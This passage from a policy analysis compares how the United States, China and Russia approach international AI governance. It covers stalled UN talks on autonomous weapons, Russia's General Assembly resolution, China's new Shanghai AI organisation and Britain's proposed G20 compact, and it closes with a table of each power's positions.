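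In the declaration, the three powers agreed in writing that no outside body should judge a state's officials without that state's permission. The phrase about state consent concerns international courts, and the declaration doesn't mention AI, so it isn't a position on AI. But an AI agency that could declare one of the three powers guilty over its objection would conflict with the same principle.

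Putin conceded that the summit had not set ambitious goals and said nobody would be forced to comply with its decisions, according to Reuters' report from Shenzhen.

The missing sentence on AI is discouraging, but the reason for its absence is unclear. The report of negotiations rests on unnamed sources, so the three governments may never have been close to agreement. They may have agreed on the substance and run out of time, or one of them may have withheld the sentence to trade for something else. The dialogue on nuclear risks could take up the subject again, but the declaration sets no date for it.

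An earlier vote shows how hard it can be to agree on a text even when governments share an aim. In late 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution demanding that humans keep control over nuclear weapons that use AI in their command systems. Nine countries voted against it, including the United States, Russia, Britain and France but not China, according to the United Nations record. Yet the United States, Britain and France had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. They probably objected more to the source of the demand than to its content. The resolution also presented the total elimination of nuclear weapons as a future goal, and countries without these weapons could outvote those that have them.

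If that reading is right, the three powers may accept limits from each other that they refuse from the UN. It also suggests they prefer to declare their own restraint without any way to check it.

### Autonomous weapons and a veto in practice

The clearest obstruction has been in talks on weapons that choose and attack targets with little or no human involvement. Governments have held these talks since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

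A group of government experts finished its work in Geneva on 4 September 2026. According to Lenta.ru, a Russian news site, the Washington Post reported that the United States and Russia had together prevented a legally binding agreement and removed several passages about human control. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Lenta.ru that the two countries were improving the text by removing value judgements and bringing it into line with existing humanitarian law. He said other experts wanted to add ideas, such as human dignity, that are hard to turn into treaty clauses. Vague clauses do make poor treaties, but countries that only wanted a clearer text could have agreed in November to start negotiating one.

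The convention's members met again from 16 to 20 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Most members then supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen wanted one within a year. By Thursday evening, other delegations had added alternatives to every important word in the text, including "consider and formulate" for "negotiate" and "instrument" for "protocol".

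The majority kept making concessions. By Friday night it was offering an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning it proposed only to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions and restrictions. The final version commits members to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but does not specify what the instrument will contain or whether it will be binding.

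Løvold clearly sympathises with the countries that wanted a treaty and blames both powers. The news agencies put more of the blame on Russia. BNN Bloomberg's *Global leaders struggle on whether to regulate ‘killer robots’ at UN conference* (2026) reported that Russia "in particular" slowed the talks, and The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) also named Russia among the countries slowing them. The evidence against Russia is therefore stronger than against the United States, although the outcome suits both. Each can now veto any move towards binding rules in this forum.

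Bessent described the agreement on human involvement in military decisions the day before the Geneva conference ended. The United States was apparently willing to state the principle with China but not to support negotiations that might make it law.

China has also been reluctant to accept written rules. At a conference in Seoul in 2024, it declined to endorse a declaration on military AI that the United States supported. Neither country endorsed the text from the next conference, held in Spain in February 2026.

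Armies may go on developing autonomous weapons unless governments decide otherwise, so a country that wanted no rules could get its way in Geneva by continuing to refuse. The majority's concessions didn't change that, just as weakening the Security Council resolution on the Strait of Hormuz had not prevented a veto. Russia's delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow that would let it accept negotiations of any kind. A council for AI could stall in the same way if its members sent delegates without the authority to decide.

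Supporters of a treaty could now take it to the UN General Assembly, as Australia did with the nuclear test ban in 1996. The Assembly might well adopt it, but the treaty wouldn't bind countries that didn't join.

Russia may resist limits on advanced AI less strongly than one would expect from these talks. It is fighting a war in which drones are very important, but it trains no frontier models. A ban on autonomous weapons would hamper its war effort now, while a cap on very large training runs would mostly restrain the United States and China. Russia might gladly support such a cap if it involved no inspectors.

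### What Russia asks for

When the UN Security Council first debated AI, in July 2023, Russia's delegate opposed creating supranational bodies to oversee the technology and said that agreements should come from dialogue among sovereign states. That position rules out a world government for AI and probably an independent agency that could overrule Russia, but it leaves room for a treaty that Russia negotiates as an equal, with a veto.

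Its own resolution shows what it would like from such a dialogue. A General Assembly committee approved the text on 24 November 2026 by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. The resolution affirms the UN's central role in coordinating the debate on AI and calls for technology transfer and stronger "digital sovereignty", according to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI. It also says that AI should not become the privilege of a few states or companies and expressly excludes military uses, according to Sputnik's Chinese edition. The full Assembly is due to consider it in December.

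China, India and Brazil voted for the Russian text, and Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, according to Govorit Moskva, a Moscow radio station. Western countries voted against. Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) reports that Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy envoy to the UN, accused them of using pretexts to delay decisions on sharing technology. RAPSI reports some of the objections other delegations raised during the negotiations: that Russia was starting a parallel negotiation, quoting selectively from the summary of the Global Dialogue and paying too much attention to open-source technology. Chumakov said that Russia had removed the most contentious passages.

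Only 79 of the 178 countries that voted supported the resolution, but it passed because abstentions don't count against it. Less than three years earlier, the Assembly had adopted a text on AI without a vote.

The resolution is more useful as a guide to what Russia wants. It calls for access to technology that Russia can't get because of sanctions and a shortage of chips. The United States and China could offer some of that access if Russia complied with a limit. They would have to decide how much advanced computing power to give a country that already puts smuggled Nvidia chips in drones and missiles.

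Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Alexander Alimov has also objected to the US calling AI "super intelligence". He called it a departure from the principle that humans should control important decisions, and linked it to Trump's aim of winning the AI race, according to Sputnik's *Russia Concerned About US Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). But a month later in Geneva, Russia was resisting negotiations on human control of weapons.

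### China's organisation in Shanghai

China has gone further than the other two in building institutions. In October 2023 it published a Global AI Governance Initiative that supported discussing an international AI body within the UN framework. In July 2025 it proposed one of its own, and on 16 July 2026 representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

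Russia is a founding member of the World AI Cooperation Organization, as are Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan. No member of the G7, the group of large western economies and Japan, signed the agreement. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) says the organisation will be an independent intergovernmental body, based in Shanghai, to promote cooperation and keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair". The article doesn't mention limits on AI, inspections or a voting rule.

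The voting rule would reveal much about China's intentions. If only China had a veto, the organisation would be an instrument of Chinese policy. If all 29 countries had one, the organisation could do little that any of them disliked. Majority voting would be the most revealing choice, because China would have accepted, at least on paper, that other countries could outvote it. Even that would prove little unless the votes could affect what Chinese companies build.

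The agreement is good evidence that China and Russia will sit in the same AI body, but weak evidence that either would accept control. Without the United States, the organisation also leaves out most of the world's compute. It may still be useful for sharing technology and agreeing on standards with poorer countries, whose support China might later use to press Washington. It could also make a common body harder to create, since each side would have to give up or merge an organisation it already led.

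According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), within about six weeks in 2026 the G7 leaders met the heads of AI companies in France, all 193 UN members met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue, and China prepared its own conference in Shanghai. The growing number of meetings has not so far produced a rule that binds any of the three powers.

### Britain's proposal

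On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to his office, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses.

China, Russia and the United States all belong to the G20, which is small enough for leaders to bargain in person. Burnham's central sentence is also close to what Xi has said about human control and what Bessent said about weapons. But the G20 works by consensus and has no inspectors or courts, and Stan reports that the United States has already asked it not to govern AI. Disclosing incidents looks like the most promising part, because Washington and Beijing have accepted it between themselves. It would be a much bigger step for all three governments to let outsiders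 test their companies' most powerful systems, and better evidence that they are willing to share control than anything they have signed so far.

The table sets out their positions in early December 2026.

| Power | Accepted | Refused | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A dialogue and an incident channel with China, and a three-way dialogue on nuclear risks | Global governance of AI, the UN's scientific panel, and a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons | What counts as an incident, whether it would write down the promise on military decisions, and whether it would trade chip controls for limits |
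| China | The same dialogues and channel, a written promise on nuclear decisions in 2024, and an AI organisation based in Shanghai | Declarations on military AI in 2024 and 2026, and any relationship in which the United States stands above it | Whether it would admit inspectors, accept a majority vote against it or keep publishing its best models |
| Russia | The three-way dialogue on nuclear risks, membership of China's organisation, and a UN role in civilian AI | Supranational oversight, UN resolutions on military AI, and negotiations on autonomous weapons | Whether it would support a cap on frontier training, and what it would want in return |
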